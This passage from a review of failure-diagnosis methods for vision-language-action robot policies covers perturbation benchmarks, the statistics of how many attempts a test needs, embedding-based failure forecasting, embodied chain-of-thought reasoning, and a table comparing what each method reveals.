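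Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which both signals look normal, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores the instruction. Monitoring actions also can't locate a fault inside the policy. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT closed its hand far from a target even though a probe could still estimate the target's position. The commands alone would have shown only that the hand was in the wrong place.

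### Changing one condition at a time

Behavioural tests look for the outside conditions that make a policy fail. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven factors separately: the object layout, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. They tested ten policies. These were some of the sharpest drops in success:

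| Policy | What changed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | camera viewpoint | 95.2% | 4.3% |
| π0 | robot's starting pose | 94.2% | 6.6% |
| Nora | camera viewpoint | 87.9% | 4.0% |
| WorldVLA | camera viewpoint | 79.1% | 0.3% |

The paper calls the changes modest, but some move the camera to twice its original distance or far around the scene. The results are also out of date for the best policies. In the original comparison, no policy exceeded 69.6% over all seven factors unless it had trained on similar changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy and 85.7% for π0.5, though changes of viewpoint and large changes in layout remain difficult for its policy.

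A well-chosen behavioural test can also show which input a policy depends on, without access to its activations. Several policies coped well with changes in lighting, so Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when all cameras were black, but three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts when only the outside camera was black. The wrist camera therefore provided much of the information they needed.

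They also gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction and report that its performance dropped significantly only on the long tasks. They conclude that the policy ignores language, which is hard to reconcile with Grant and colleagues' finding that the same kind of policy usually fails on LIBERO-Goal without an instruction.

Testing one factor at a time misses interactions between factors. Suppose a policy normally succeeds 95% of the time, but only 60% with a moved camera and 70% with image noise. If the two effects were independent, the policy would succeed 44% of the time with both (0.60 × 0.70/0.95). Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that success rates were consistently lower than this calculation predicts.

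### How many attempts a test needs

If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 90%, but its true rate could be quite different. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of attempts and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 70–97%. If it then succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts under a red light, its measured success rate has dropped by 20 percentage points, but a difference at least this large would arise about a quarter of the time even if the light had no effect. With 180 successes in 200 attempts, the interval narrows to 85–93%. Testing twelve conditions that precisely takes 2,400 attempts, or 40 hours if each lasts a minute.

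Running two policies on the same tasks makes better use of the attempts, because only the tasks where their results differ are informative. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared two new policies with their baselines on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one attempt per task. For one pair, only the new policy solved 71 of the tasks with a changed camera, and only its baseline solved 9 others, a split far too uneven to be chance. For the other pair, the numbers were 31 and 28, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 80% of the time.

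Automated searches make testing more efficient by concentrating on conditions likely to cause failure. *FATE-VLA* (2026) tries a diverse set of conditions and trains a model on the results to predict which others will make the policy fail. Across four VLAs, it raised the failure rate by up to 29.7% compared with random testing. Such a search is good for finding faults to examine, but its failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the policy fails in ordinary use, because the search selects hard conditions.

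### Forecasting failures from embeddings

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict how well a policy will perform under new conditions without running the robot in them. They use an image-editing model to change one factor, such as the lighting or table colour, in ordinary camera images from the start of attempts. They then pass the edited images through the policy and measure the average cosine distance between each edited image's embedding and its nearest neighbours among embeddings of ordinary images.

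The threshold comes from the policy's known success rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, they choose the distance that flags about 35% of ordinary images. The forecast for a new condition is then

predicted success = 1 − share of edited images flagged.

So if 60 of 100 images with red lighting exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 40%.

Majumdar and colleagues compared the forecasts with more than 500 attempts on a real arm, covering two policies and twelve conditions. The average error was 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. They describe these errors as roughly the noise to expect from about 20 attempts per condition. But this noise is greatest when a policy succeeds half the time, and even then 20 attempts give an average error of only about 9 points. The forecasts for the first policy were therefore about as accurate as the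 test could show, but noise alone doesn't explain the 19-point error for the second. The forecasts ranked the conditions fairly well for both policies, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7.

Raising or lowering the table reduced one policy's success from about 65% to 10%, whereas a person standing close to the table hardly affected it. The forecast correctly predicted this difference, which people might not have guessed. The researchers then collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts and trained this policy further. Its success in those conditions rose to two to seven times its earlier level. It also rose in other lighting and background conditions, so a comparison with the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions would help show how much the forecasts contributed.

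These results can be reconciled with those of the detector that flagged every success in an unfamiliar scene, because Majumdar and colleagues predict an average over many attempts. A distance can rank conditions correctly even if it predicts the outcome of any single attempt poorly. Their method would still underestimate a policy that copes well with unfamiliar scenes, and it can't detect invisible changes, such as a heavier object. The Nuisance Mass Ratio also relates success to a policy's response to altered images, but it measures the influence of irrelevant regions instead of unfamiliarity.

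### Written reasoning

Some policies produce a readable record as they run. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write text before each action. The text restates the task, lists a plan, names the current step and gives a simple movement such as "move left", followed by the gripper's position in the image and a box around each object. This raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks with new objects, scenes and instructions.

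The text a policy writes before acting helps distinguish between possible faults. If a gripper misses a bowl and the bowl's bounding box in the text is in the wrong place, the policy probably located the bowl wrongly. If the box is right but the written direction of movement is wrong, the fault is more likely to be in planning. If both are right, the error may have occurred when the policy converted the text into an action.

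The policy's text can explain a failure only if the action depends on that text, and the training doesn't guarantee this. Zawalski and colleagues used other models to add the training texts to demonstrations that had already been recorded. An object detector supplied the bounding boxes, a program derived the movements from the recorded robot positions, and the language model Gemini wrote a plan to fit them. The policy therefore learned to write a plausible account of a demonstration, and it can still compute its action directly from the image. People could correct the robot by editing its text, which shows that the text can influence the action, but not that the text includes everything that did.

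To test this for a particular failure, a researcher could change only the written position of the bowl and check whether the hand follows. Generating the text also slows down the policy, which has to produce about 350 tokens per step instead of 7. Keeping the plan fixed for several steps reduces the delay, but the plan may then be out of date when the failure occurs.

### Which question each method answers

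In the table, "where" means the part of the policy's input or computation that contains the fault, and "why" means a cause that someone could try to fix.

| Method | What it needs | Whether it fails | When | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | many attempts under controlled changes | yes, as a success rate | no | sometimes, which input matters | which outside condition triggers the failure |
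| Predictive red teaming | embeddings of ordinary and edited images | a forecast for each condition | no | no | which visible condition is risky |
| Action monitors | actions and recorded attempts | yes, mainly for erratic behaviour | often during the attempt | no | no |
| Video monitors | video and a task description | yes, including steady failures | usually late | no | sometimes, which step went wrong |
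| Detectors trained on activations | activations and labelled attempts | yes, less reliably on new tasks | sometimes before the mistake is visible | no | at most a rough failure type |
| Written reasoning | a policy trained to produce it | no | the step where the text goes wrong | suggests a stage | suggests a cause, if the action follows the text |
| Probes and named features | activations and labels for what they represent | only with a detector added | when an encoded quantity goes wrong | where information is readable | suggests a cause |
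| Masking | altered images and repeated runs of the policy | only indirectly | no | which image regions affect the action | suggests a brittle feature |
| Patching and clamping | the ability to change activations during an attempt | no | no | which layers or features affect movement | yes, if correcting the suspected fault prevents the failure |
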